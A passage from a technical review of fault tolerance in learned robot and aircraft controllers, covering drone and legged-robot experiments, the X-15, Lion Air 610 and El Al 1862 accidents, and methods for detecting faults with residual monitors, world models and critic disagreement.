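A positive value means that the two point in broadly the same direction, and the program counts this as agreement.

| Agrees with long memory? | Agrees with short memory? | Interpretation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Conditions are unchanged | Learn |
| No | No | A shock, or a change still under way | Do not learn |
| Yes | No | A shock has disturbed only the short memory | Learn |
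| No | Yes | A lasting change has occurred | Replace the long memory with the short one, then learn |

When the program does learn, closer agreement with the long memory leads to a larger adjustment. Tan and Tzoumas compared this rule with learning at a constant rate and with no learning, using the same policy each time. The table gives the average position error in metres over ten simulated flights.

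| Disturbance | No learning | Constant rate | Two memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting increase and one shock | 1.812 | 0.929 | 0.478 |
| Six shocks only | 0.052 | 0.162 | 0.006 |
| Regular oscillation and one shock | 0.191 | 0.255 | 0.145 |
| Gradual rise and fall, and one shock | 0.531 | 0.133 | 0.068 |

With shocks alone, learning at a constant rate tripled the error compared with not learning. The controller learned the wrong correction from each shock, which the two memories largely prevented.

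Tan and Tzoumas give the sudden jump or drop caused by a motor failure as an example of an event to ignore. But their simulated shocks ended after about a tenth of a second, whereas a motor failure is permanent. After the first jolt, the gradients might become consistent, and the program would then treat the failure as a new lasting condition. That could help it control the drone, but it would raise no alarm. The simulation also treats disturbances as pushes on the whole drone, so it leaves out the most dangerous effect of a dead motor, which is to tip the drone over.

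### Walking with a disabled joint

Researchers have disabled joints on real legged robots, and *FT-WBC* reports the most detailed results. The robot was a four-legged Unitree Go2 with an arm on its back. In each trial, it picked up an object from the floor and placed it on a table with one faulty leg joint. The joint was weak (a tenth of normal torque in the paper's simulations), powerless or locked. Training included weak and powerless joints but not locked ones. Each cell shows how many of 20 trials ended without a fall, followed by how many ended with the object on the table.

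| Table height | Weak joint | Powerless joint | Locked joint (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 20, 19 | 20, 18 | 19, 16 |
| 75 cm | 20, 18 | 19, 16 | 17, 14 |
| 90 cm | 19, 16 | 16, 13 | 14, 9 |

The robot stayed upright in 50 of 60 trials with a locked joint, which is strong evidence that a policy can keep a real robot upright despite a new kind of fault. It fell ten times with a locked joint, five times with a powerless one and once with a weak one. The difference between locked and powerless joints could be due to chance.

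The paper attributes the low success rate at the highest table to a safety feature that limits how far the robot tilts when a leg is faulty. That can explain only some of the failures, because six of the 11 unsuccessful trials with a locked joint at 90 cm were falls. In the other five, the robot stayed upright but didn't finish the task.

Since the policy's fault estimator was trained only on lost torque, the policy may respond to a locked joint as if it were weak. This would be a mild misattribution, because the estimator would still identify the right joint. In simulation, removing the estimator cut survival with locked joints from 91 to 76 per cent, so its output was useful even for this new fault. The physical trials did not include a healthy robot or a version without the estimator, so they do not show how much the estimator helped on the real robot.

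In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a policy without any faults, using randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The policy's memory can reach back about 18 seconds. When they locked one knee of a real four-legged robot, it tipped at first, then walked on the other three legs after two or three seconds. With its lower legs cut short, it took seven or eight seconds to adapt. A robot with locked wheels switched from rolling to stepping. The policy can also use its memory of a fall to do better on the next attempt.

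The locked-knee result is a counterexample to the idea that an adaptive policy fails when it meets a fault it wasn't trained on. But the training varied how far joints could move, and a locked knee resembles a joint with almost no range, so the fault may be closer to the training conditions than it looks. Liu and colleagues present these tests as demonstrations and give no success rates. A walking robot can also survive a few seconds of poor control, and even a fall, more easily than a drone can.

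Other trials tested faults that had been included in training. Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, switched off both hind legs of a Go2, which then dragged itself across flat ground with its front legs. They later switched off only the left hind leg, and the robot crossed rocky ground on the other three legs. A network diagnoses the fault and selects one of four controllers, specialised for a healthy robot, a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg or two failed hind legs. It would have to assign any other fault to one of these four controllers. Turrisi and colleagues describe a single sequence of runs and give no success rate.

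*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* used a much heavier robot, the 68 kg Kyon, which kept walking on flat ground after one knee suddenly lost power. The paper notes that most earlier trials used small robots, which can recover with quick steps that a heavy robot cannot make. It shows the Kyon trial in a series of photographs but does not report the number of attempts.

### Tests that engineers avoid

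Researchers stop tests before they wreck their equipment, so there is the least evidence about the conditions where failure is most likely. Kumar and colleagues cut tests short when a method failed badly, the drone researchers grounded a policy that caused shaking, and Eschmann and colleagues did not test their larger drones at their limits.

Simulations can test many more cases than trials on real robots. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, tested 14,716 combinations of task and weakened joints. Their method, which estimates the strength of each joint, beat an ordinary policy on every task. But a simulated arm with weakened joints still stacked one cube on another in only 27 per cent of runs with their method, compared with 12 per cent with the ordinary policy. A video of one successful run would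 not have shown how often the arm failed.

The physical faults were also milder than real breakage in some respects. The Kyon researchers simulated a fault by scaling down the torque command, and Turrisi and colleagues could switch the disabled legs back on. A joint disabled in this way has no grinding gears, loose parts or false position readings. The smaller propeller in the *MAVEN* flights was also a fault without these kinds of side effects.

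Almost nobody reports what a policy had inferred when a real machine failed. *FT-WBC* records 16 falls in 180 trials. Its estimator produced a fault probability for every leg joint throughout, but the paper does not give those probabilities for the moments before the falls. They would show whether the falls were silent failures, with a low probability for the faulty joint, or whether the estimator had detected the fault and the robot still could not stay up.

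## Aircraft accidents and flight tests

Accident investigations provide the fullest records of machines lost to real faults. None of the three accidents below involved a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The X-15 rocket plane had a hand-designed adaptive control system, the Lion Air jet had a system that followed fixed rules, and the El Al freighter depended on its crew. These cases show how an aircraft can be lost when its controller or crew responds to a fault as if it were a normal condition, but they can't be used to estimate how often learned policies would do the same.

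### How the X-15's adaptive system worked

The X-15 rocket plane climbed to the edge of space and glided home. A small movement of its tail surfaces turned it sharply in thick air but did almost nothing in the thin air at the top of the climb. A system that damps unwanted rotation therefore needs a different *gain* at each stage of the flight. The gain is the number of degrees the system moves the tail for each degree per second of rotation.

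On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gain. The third had a system called the MH-96, which adjusted the gain without measuring the air. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, explain the principle. Any feedback loop of this kind starts to oscillate if the gain is too high, and the MH-96 aimed to stay just short of that point. A filter picked out vibration at the frequency where the loop would begin to shake, and a circuit compared its amplitude $A$ with a preset level $A_{\text{ref}}$. In simplified form,

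$$\frac{dK}{dt} = c\,(A_{\text{ref}} - A),$$

where $K$ is the gain and $c$ sets how fast it changes. If the loop was quiet, the gain rose, and if it shook, the gain fell. In thin air the loop stayed quiet even at a high gain, so the gain climbed to its maximum.

A high gain therefore indicated thin air, so the designers used the gain to decide when to run the reaction controls, the small rockets that steered the X-15 above most of the atmosphere. To save fuel, the MH-96 switched them on when the average gain rose to 90 per cent and off when it fell to 60 per cent.

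The MH-96 usually worked well. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes simulator tests in which engineers changed the aircraft's stability so much that nobody could fly it unaided, but it still handled acceptably with the MH-96. NASA also judged the third X-15 better than the other two for leaving and re-entering the atmosphere.

One weakness was that vibration in the filter's frequency band could have other causes. Thompson and Welsh list turbulence, structural bending, the pilot's stick movements and electrical noise, all of which tended to lower the gain as if the loop were about to oscillate. A large, slow signal could cause the opposite error by overloading the electronics and hiding the vibration, and the gain would then rise past the safe level.

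### X-15 flight 3-65

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 on its 65th flight, with a planned peak of 250,000 feet (76 km). The flight ended in an accident that killed him. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), no other aerospace flight accident had killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a NASA review by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

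| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 drops from the B-52 |
| 10:31:07 | Electrical arcing begins at about 27 km |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports warning lights for the flight-data computer and instruments |
| 10:31:40 | Adams starts rocking the wings for an experiment, and the nose begins to drift right |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports that the pitch and roll dampers have dropped out |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to manual control of the rockets |
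| 10:33:25 | The flight controller says that the aircraft is in good shape |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The spin ends in an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The tail surfaces begin to oscillate |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The arcing came from the motor of an experimental probe in a wingtip pod. Managers had not required environmental tests of such equipment because they did not consider it critical to the flight. The electrical noise reached the MH-96, and Thompson and Welsh report that it frequently drove the gains below the right level and slowed their return. They based this part of the explanation on recordings of the gain during the flight and their knowledge of the circuit.

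The error would have mattered little in the lower atmosphere, because the X-15 handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But near the top of the climb, the error switched off the automatic rockets. The switching logic took low gain to mean thick air, where the tail surfaces would be enough, and allowed for no other cause. The automatic rockets stayed off for almost all of the flight above the atmosphere.

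Nothing in the cockpit indicated this. Thompson and Welsh add that the problem was hard to notice by feel. When the rockets first switched off, the tail surfaces still worked. Later, the rockets happened to come back on just before each scheduled manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded when Adams moved the stick.

Once Adams took manual control of the rockets, he turned the nose further off course, which the automatic control would have resisted. His main attitude instrument had two modes, and Barshi and colleagues found that his inputs suited the mode he was not using. The aircraft began to spin at about 70 km, while pointing sideways to its path and moving at nearly five times the speed of sound.

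The spin caused two further errors in the control system. The fast rotation and Adams's large stick movements hid the vibration that normally lowered the gain, so all the gains rose to their maximum. Another circuit, designed to detect a failed gyroscope, disconnected the yaw measurement because the aircraft was turning faster than 20 degrees per second. The circuit treated a real motion as a sensor failure, which is misattribution in reverse, and again the pilot received no warning.

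The aircraft came out of the spin at about 37 km and fell into denser air. The gain should have dropped but didn't, and the control loop became unstable. The tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, so each swing took about three-quarters of a second. The same surfaces controlled roll, so Adams lost effective control of both pitch and roll. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from this oscillation.

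The MH-96 was one of several causes of the accident. Barshi and colleagues conclude that Adams would very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. The controllers knew about the warning lights and the dampers, and their own data had turned erratic a minute after launch, yet they kept telling Adams that all was well. They also had no display of the aircraft's heading. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the accident board recommended installing one.

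Adams was also supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. Barshi and colleagues think he forgot, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillation. They also stress his extreme workload. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) likewise find in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* that the electrical, control and instrument failures strongly affected his decisions. The original board suspected vertigo, but the later review found no evidence that disorientation had harmed his flying during the boost or the experiments.

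Thompson and Welsh also blame how engineers had fitted the system to an existing aircraft. Faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented this particular loss of control. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* proposes a different adaptive controller that allows for the actuators' limits. But Thompson and Welsh still fault the adaptive feature, because it was meant to cope with whatever conditions the aircraft met. It worked as designed, but its designers had not considered this combination of conditions.

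### Lion Air 610

The Boeing 737 MAX has a vane on each side of its nose to measure the angle of attack. When the flaps are up, a system called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) responds to a high angle of attack by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS does not learn or adapt. On 29 October 2018, it repeatedly pushed down the nose of Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the sea about 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta. All 189 people on board died.

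The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives the readings second by second. At one point early in the flight, the left vane showed 18 degrees and the right vane −3. KNKT's summary of the investigation, *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), adds that MCAS received data only from the faulty vane.

The aircraft's other measurements could have exposed the error. In steady flight through still air, the angle of attack $\alpha$ is roughly the pitch angle $\theta$ minus the angle of climb $\gamma$:

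$$\alpha \approx \theta - \gamma.$$

Sixteen seconds after those readings, the nose was 3 degrees up and the aircraft was climbing at about 1,500 feet per minute. Its ground speed was about 322 knots, or 32,600 feet per minute, which gives a climb angle of about 2.6 degrees. The angle of attack was therefore close to zero. The estimate is rough because the aircraft was not flying steadily, but an error of 18 degrees is far too large to be explained by unsteady flight.

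According to KNKT's timeline, after the crew retracted the flaps for the second time, MCAS moved the tail for a few seconds and the captain moved it back with a switch on the control wheel. MCAS usually started again about five seconds after the crew stopped trimming. It did this 21 times in just over five minutes. The captain's corrections kept the recorded setting of the tail between about 4.5 and 6.3 units, on a scale where lower settings push the nose down and zero is the limit.

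The captain then asked the first officer, who had been reading checklists and talking to air traffic control, to take over. The timeline does not mention the captain explaining how often the tail needed correcting. Over the next 53 seconds, the automatic system trimmed nose-down for a total of 23 seconds, while the first officer trimmed nose-up for only ten. The trim setting fell to 0.3 units. The first officer was pulling on the control column with 93 pounds of force, but the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

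The handover ended the compensation that had been containing the fault. On this type of aircraft, pulling the column back normally stops the tail from trimming nose-down. Boeing had to modify that function when it added MCAS, and here the tail kept moving despite the pull. The crew could still have cut power to the tail's motor with a pair of switches.

The crew had warnings of this failure, but none identified the vane or MCAS as the cause. A stall-warning device shook the captain's control column for most of the flight, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The crew worked through a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which matched part of what they saw. KNKT's summary describes MCAS as undisclosed, so the pilots had little reason to suspect it.

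Boeing also intended every 737 MAX to display a message when the readings from its two angle-of-attack vanes differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. Because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. About a fifth of airlines had bought that display, but Lion Air had not. It is uncertain how much the message would have helped, because Boeing did not regard it as a safety feature and the procedure for it called for no action by the crew.

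The aircraft had shown similar symptoms on its previous flight. Engineers in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure lines and cleaned an electrical connector. Their tests then gave satisfactory results, and they released the aircraft with the faulty vane still in place. According to KNKT's summary, the problem was not fixed because the previous crew's fault report was incomplete. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the investigators also named inadequate pilot training among the main causes. The false reading started the sequence, but a second vane in the calculation, a fuller report or early use of the switches might each have stopped it.

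### El Al 1862

In the third accident, the crew did not know the full extent of the damage. On 4 October 1992, a Boeing 747 freighter was climbing away from Amsterdam when the inner engine on its right wing broke off and struck the outer engine, which also broke off. The engines damaged the front edge of the wing, and the aircraft lost two of its hydraulic systems. Eight minutes later it crashed into a block of flats, killing the four people on board and 43 on the ground.

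The Netherlands Aviation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report 92-11* (1994) explains that the crew could not see the engines or the damaged part of the wing from the cockpit. They reported a fire in one engine and then a loss of thrust from engines 3 and 4, which they told the controllers were "out". That was true, but it described a known emergency, the loss of two engines on one side. According to Boeing's training manual, the rudder should be enough in that case to let the pilot keep the control wheel almost level.

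At 260 knots, however, the aircraft needed full rudder and 60 to 70 per cent of the available roll control just to stay under control. The gap between this and the manual's figure is a residual in the sense used earlier, and it was a sign of a problem worse than the loss of two engines. But the pilots were dealing with a fire warning, conflicting checklists and a barely controllable aircraft, and the Board concludes that they were in no position to assess the situation correctly.

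The aircraft became harder to control as it slowed to land. Both wings produced about the same lift at a small angle of attack, but flying slower required a larger angle, where the damaged right wing produced less lift than the left and the aircraft rolled towards it. When the aircraft sank too fast, the crew added power, but both remaining engines were on the left, so the extra thrust also rolled the aircraft to the right. The rolling force soon exceeded what the controls could counteract.

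Correct information about the damage never reached the controllers handling the emergency. People on yachts near where the engines fell radioed the coastguard that an aircraft had lost part of an engine. The coastguard telephoned air traffic control, where staff replied that they already knew about the aircraft. The Board doubted that the information would have changed the outcome and judged a safe landing "highly improbable, if not virtually impossible".

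El Al 1862 is therefore weak evidence that a wrong explanation caused a crash. A crew that misjudged the damage and a crew that had no way to land might have left the same flight data, so the two possibilities are hard to separate. In March 1993, another 747 lost an engine and suffered severe wing damage near Anchorage, and its crew landed safely despite serious control problems. But that aircraft had lost only one engine, so its landing does not show what the El Al crew could have achieved.

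### Flight tests with simulated failures

Flight tests can simulate a failure that the pilot can switch off. NASA did this with a modified F-15 fighter whose control system included a neural network that kept learning in flight. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) describe the tests in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project with Adaptation to a Simulated Stabilator Failure*. The aircraft's computers held one of the two movable tail surfaces still, as if it had jammed. With only one surface moving, a command to raise the nose also rolls the aircraft. The network adjusted the commands to make the aircraft respond more like a model of how it should fly.

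Pilots tried to hold formation with another aircraft, with and without the network's help. The network generally improved the pitch response, but in roll the aircraft tended towards a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's delayed response reinforce each other. The network was correcting for real effects of the jam, so the oscillation was not a result of misattribution. A correction can therefore help in one axis and make the aircraft harder to fly in another, and a single average score could hide this.

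NASA later flight-tested adaptive control on a full-size F-18. Pavlock, Larson and Less write that the aim was to make aircraft safer after structural damage or a control surface failure.

Of the reinforcement-learning policies discussed earlier, the closest equivalents are those that Zhou and colleagues and Eschmann and colleagues flew on drones with mismatched propellers. Both teams changed the propellers before take-off, and neither reported a part failing in flight. The learned controllers for the Cessna Citation and for the aircraft with a damaged wing were tested with faults only in simulation.

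### Comparing these aircraft with learned policies

The Lion Air accident closely resembles what happened in simulation to the Airbus policy that Koopman and Zammit-Mangion trained without sensor errors. The policy performed badly when its angle-of-attack reading drifted, even though, unlike MCAS, it had other data with which to check that reading. Giving a policy more sensors therefore does not guarantee that it will stop relying on a single one.

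Any controller that holds an aircraft steady can hide damage by compensating for it, whether people designed the controller or an algorithm trained it. Over the X-15's 65 flights with the MH-96, NASA counted ten lasting electronic failures. Two affected the system's performance, and the pilot noticed one of those. Maintenance technicians found the other eight on the ground. The MH-96 had two parallel channels, and if one failed, the other could raise its gain to compensate. The system also masked uneven thrust and changes in the aircraft's balance, which made the X-15 easier to fly but removed cues that pilots were used to. Thompson and Welsh say that as the aircraft slowed, it felt solid until the pilot lost control. They attribute this to the system holding whatever rotation rate the pilot commanded, which a non-adaptive controller can also do.

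A late handover is dangerous when the person taking over doesn't know how much the controls have been compensating for a fault. The Lion Air first officer took over an aircraft that had needed constant correction, and Adams took manual control while the MH-96 was still engaged. A person who takes over from a learned policy could face the same problem. The policy's latest command shows what it is doing, but not how much of the command compensates for a fault or how little control is left.

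The accidents cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because investigators study flights that ended badly. A flight on which a controller compensated for a weak part may leave only a line in a maintenance log. Eight of the X-15's ten electronic failures had no effect on its flying. Judging adaptive control only by the flight that crashed would make it look far more dangerous than it was.

Learned policies also work differently from these aircraft systems. Engineers could trace the MH-96's errors to a filter and two switching levels, and those of MCAS to one vane. A learned policy may combine dozens of measurements through thousands of weights, and its response to a fault may not resemble its response to any ordinary condition. But training can remove some of these weaknesses. Engineers train many policies on noisy measurements, so the interference that lowered the X-15's gains might not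 affect them. That depends on how closely the simulated noise resembles the real interference. The X-15's came from an arcing motor in a wingtip experiment, which few engineers would think to simulate.

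## Tests of monitors that try to notice a fault

A program that compared the faulty vane's readings on Lion Air 610 with the aircraft's other measurements could have raised an alarm early in the flight. Many monitors for learned policies work in a similar way, by predicting a measurement and checking it against the real one. This is harder for learned policies because engineers train them to work in many conditions, and the monitor has to avoid false alarms in all of them.

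### From residual to alarm

At each step, the monitor predicts the next measurement from recent measurements and commands. One large residual may be noise, so a common method, the cumulative sum, adds the errors up over time. To watch for measurements that come out too low, it calculates

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - k),$$

where $e_t$ is the shortfall of the measurement below the prediction and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary error. The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes a threshold $h$. Occasional errors drain away, but a persistent one keeps raising the sum.

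In the earlier wind example, the weak actuator left a steady shortfall of 1 at the command $u = 15$, with noise of standard deviation 1. The table shows how a monitor with $k = 0.5$ would perform at 50 readings a second, using a standard approximation and assuming that the noise is independent from one reading to the next.

| Threshold $h$ | Average time to detect the fault | Average time between false alarms |
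|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 s | 19 s |
| 10 | 0.4 s | 47 minutes |
| 15 | 0.6 s | 117 hours |
| 20 | 0.8 s | 17,000 hours |

Each extra fifth of a second makes false alarms about 150 times rarer. Real errors don't behave like this, which makes faults harder to detect. A gust pushes a drone the same way for many readings in a row, so the sum climbs much as it would after a fault.

### Why varied training makes detection harder

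Suppose the monitor in that example always predicts a healthy vehicle's acceleration in still air, which is 10 at $u = 10$. Across the training range, the real acceleration at this command ranges from 6 to 14, so the monitor has to tolerate errors of up to 4 to avoid raising alarms in conditions the policy can handle. The broken actuator produces an acceleration of exactly 6 in still air, so it causes no alarm, though it would have with the narrower wind range considered earlier.

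An adaptive predictor, which estimates the current conditions from recent history, can use a much tighter threshold because its errors soon shrink after the wind changes. They also shrink after the actuator weakens, because its estimate settles on "weakest actuator, strongest headwind" and it correctly predicts 6. A sudden fault may cause a short burst of errors first, but so may a gust, and a slow loss of power may cause none.

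A monitor could also watch the estimate. In the example, the estimate stays at the extreme end of both ranges, which would be suspicious if it lasted for a whole flight in calm weather. Some faults would still produce an estimate in the middle of the training range, where it would not look unusual.

### A benchmark from 2021

In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) built an early set of standard tests for this problem. They used seven simulated systems, including a pole balanced on a cart, a lunar lander and several walking robots. A trained policy ran normally until a random moment, when one of eight changes began. Four affected the sensors: added noise, a reading stuck at zero, a reading multiplied by a constant, and a slow drift. The other four were wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity, and altered parts, such as a weaker engine. They avoided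 changes that made the policy crash at once, since those are trivial to detect.

Their best monitor used five recurrent networks, each trained on 10,000 normal runs. Each network produced eight sample predictions, and the anomaly score was the average distance between these 40 predictions and the real measurement. The monitor raised alarms based on a cumulative sum of the scores.

The scores ranked abnormal steps above normal ones 98 to 100 per cent of the time for sensor faults on six of the seven systems (guessing would give 50 per cent). For changes in the physics, the figure was only 78 to 87 per cent. Those changes also tended to reduce performance more. The one-legged hopping robot's average reward fell from 2,678 to between 1,777 and 1,951 with sensor faults, and to between 1,474 and 1,597 with altered physics.

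Alarms came about 3 to 7 steps after the change, on average, but the monitor also raised alarms on 7 to 17 per cent of normal steps. A program that raised alarms at random on 10 per cent of steps would have an average delay of about ten steps without detecting anything. At 50 steps a second, it would also raise five false alarms a second. Danesh and Fern wrote that the false-alarm rate needed to improve by orders of magnitude.

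Predicting further ahead made slow sensor drift easier to detect, because small errors had time to build up. But it made a dead sensor harder to detect, so a single prediction distance doesn't suit every fault.

### A world model as a monitor

Some reinforcement-learning methods train a *world model*, a network that predicts how the machine will move and what reward it will receive, so that the policy can practise on predictions instead of in a slower simulator. Engineers usually discard the world model after training. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) kept it running to detect anomalies. At every step it predicted the next 16 steps, and the monitor later averaged the errors in those predictions, so a sudden change took 16 steps to affect the average fully.

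In one test, gravity increased by 50 per cent while a simulated two-legged figure was walking. The figure dropped to its knees, then kept trying to get up and falling again, and the prediction error rose with each fall. The error was a clear sign of trouble, but it came with the falls and so gave little time to prevent them.

Another test came closer to a component fault. Domberg and Schildbach tripled the gear ratio of a simulated arm's elbow while the arm was holding a ball in place, so the joint turned much further for the same command. The average error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0, and the largest mismatch was in the elbow's speed, which would help an engineer find the fault. But earlier in the same run, the error had reached about 1.5 while the healthy arm was picking up the ball, so a fixed threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have raised a false alarm. The error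 in predicted reward also rose sharply after the change and might have separated the two cases better.

They also hit a real 600 g drone with a broomstick as it flew around a one-metre square. The prediction error peaked, then returned to normal once the drone had steadied itself. Throughout the flight, the error fluctuated more than in simulation because the world model had learned from an imperfect simulator. The drone climbed more slowly than predicted for the entire flight, so even a healthy machine can have a lasting prediction error.

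These results are recordings of individual runs, so they can't provide a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. This world model and the predictors in the 2021 benchmark also learned from one standard version of each machine, so neither study tested a monitor that has to tolerate a wide range of training conditions.

### Critics trained to disagree

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (first author Danesh) presents UARL, a method that varies the training range and uses several critics, the networks that estimate future return. Critics trained on the same data may happen to give similar estimates in conditions none of them has seen, so UARL trains them to give different estimates there.

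It needs two sets of simulated data. The familiar set $D$ comes from the current training range, and the altered set $D'$ comes from physics just outside it. Each critic $Q_i$ learns by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[(Q_i - y_i)^2\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D'}\left[\exp\left(-\frac{(Q_i - y_i)^2}{2\delta^2}\right)\right].$$

$y_i$ is the critic's usual learning target, which is the reward just received plus the critic's discounted estimate for the next step. The first term makes the critic accurate on familiar data. The second term is largest when the critic matches its target on altered data, so training pushes it away from that target. The critics start from different random weights and tend to move to different values. $\delta$ determines how close counts as a match, and $\lambda$ keeps the second term at about a tenth of the total.

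UARL then checks whether the policy is ready to deploy. A safe existing controller runs the real machine for a short time, and the critics evaluate the recordings. If the critics' variance is above a threshold, set so that about 95 per cent of familiar data falls below it, the policy is not ready. The engineers then widen the training range, train further and check again.

On a simulated four-legged robot, the range of body masses used in training grew in stages to ten times normal. UARL's critics still disagreed about masses outside the current range and agreed about those inside it, while four other methods were less consistent. This is evidence that a monitor can still work after the training range widens, at least when the change it must detect is a more extreme value of the property varied in training. In a related test, the critics' disagreement about the target conditions fell over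 three stages of training as the policy's return under those conditions rose. Three stages are too few to show that disagreement predicts return, because longer training could have caused both changes.

The method's real-robot test used ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot with 12 motor-driven joints. The first policy had trained with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the robot's base. It walked steadily in simulation, but the gate rejected it because the critics' outputs differed too much on ten recordings from the real robot. After further training with up to 3 kg added or removed, the policy passed. The engineers widened the friction range in the same way. The robot then walked on concrete, carpet and coated stone in 60-second trials, and carried a 3 kg payload, without a failure. These trials used the approved policy, so they don't show whether the rejected one would have failed.

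### When the training range is wrong

The same study describes what can happen to a walking robot when engineers set the range in the wrong place:

| Error in the training range | What the policy learns | Danger on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mass too high | To hold the body too high | It tips over |
| Mass too low | To crouch close to the ground | Its feet collide, and its joints strain and wear |
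| Friction too high | To rely on grip that isn't there | It slips and falls |

Ordinary scores in simulation did not reveal these problems, because the simulator used for scoring contained the same error. A gait that suits a 60 kg robot scores well on a simulated 60 kg robot, whatever the real one weighs. The paper illustrates these failures with pictures and gives no trial counts, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. None of these failures requires a broken part, since a policy can act on wrong assumptions about an intact robot from its first step.

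The gate can catch such errors because it uses recordings from the real machine. But recordings of a healthy robot can't show that a motor will fail next month, so the gate can't predict later breaks. Widening the range may make that failure harder to detect. A fault that makes the robot move as if it carried an extra 2 kg would fall outside the first ANYmal range but inside the second, where the critics have learned to agree. Low disagreement also doesn't prove that conditions are familiar, according to the paper, since critics can agree by coincidence.

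UARL's critics can also serve as a monitor during a run. In one test, the ground friction under a simulated two-legged runner jumped from 0.5 to 0.8, and the disagreement among the critics rose well above its normal level. The critics of three other methods did not respond to the change, but this comparison is weaker than it looks because those methods had trained on data with a friction of 0.8. A fairer comparison used a simulated ANYmal with masses and friction outside the training range. UARL clearly separated these conditions from familiar ones, while ordinarily trained critics gave heavily overlapping values. All these tests changed mass, friction or noise, and none broke a joint or a motor.

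### Commands that reveal a fault

All the monitors so far rely on whatever evidence appears during operation. The alternative is to give commands that make a fault and an ordinary condition produce different measurements, which is how the two became distinguishable in the wind example. In *Excitation Operator based Fault Separation Applied to a Quadrotor UAV*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried this on a real four-rotor drone with a hand-designed controller. They wanted to distinguish three conditions: a rotor that delivers only part of its commanded thrust, an ageing motor that responds slowly, and an off-centre load. In ordinary flight, all three disturb the drone's rotation in overlapping ways.

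A drone with four rotors needs all four to control its height, roll, pitch and heading, so none is free for testing. The proposed solution is to give up control of the heading. The drone may then turn slowly, but three rotors can control its height, roll and pitch while the fourth follows test commands.

First, the program holds the test rotor at its normal hovering thrust, a quarter of the drone's weight. A slow motor reaches the same steady thrust as a fast one, so ageing has no effect here, and the ratio of delivered to commanded thrust gives the loss of power. The program can estimate the off-centre load at the same time. Next, it varies the rotor's command in a sine wave. A slow motor can't keep up, so its thrust rises and falls by less than the command. If the motor's response time is $T$ and the wave's frequency is $\beta$, their motor model shrinks the wave by a factor of

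$$\frac{1}{1 + T^2\beta^2}.$$

In an invented example, a motor with a response time of 0.05 seconds delivers 80 per cent of the wave at 10 radians per second. If ageing doubles the response time, it delivers 50 per cent.

The flight tests used faults created in software and a load error caused by a badly placed battery. Zhou and colleagues give the average error of their fault estimate as about 5 per cent in one place and 9 per cent in another, both well below the figures for the methods they compared it with. In 1,000 simulated flights, their method misdiagnosed 3.7 per cent of cases, against 5.1 and 6.3 per cent for two alternatives.

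The test made the drone fly worse while it lasted:

| Stage of the flight | Average position error |
|---|---|
| Faulty, before the test | 0.14 m |
| Constant test command | 0.19 m |
| Sine-wave test command | 0.31 m |
| After the diagnosis | 0.08 m |

The error more than doubled during the sine wave, then fell below its starting level because the controller could compensate for the right fault. The temporary increase is worth accepting in open air, but not a few centimetres from a wall. The test also examines only one rotor at a time and relies on the fault staying constant throughout. A learned policy would also have to fly with one rotor outside its control, which its training may never have included.

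### Unfamiliar conditions and failing runs

A monitor that detects every change in conditions may still not reliably indicate whether the policy needs help. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested a large pre-trained policy that controls a simulated robot arm using camera images and written instructions. It succeeded in 57 of 100 ordinary runs and in 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

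A perfect novelty detector would raise an alarm in every run with the rectangle and in no others. It would catch 83 of the 126 failures (66 per cent) and miss the 43 that happened in ordinary runs. It would also raise false alarms in 17 of the 74 successful runs (23 per cent), even though it correctly classified every image as unusual or ordinary.

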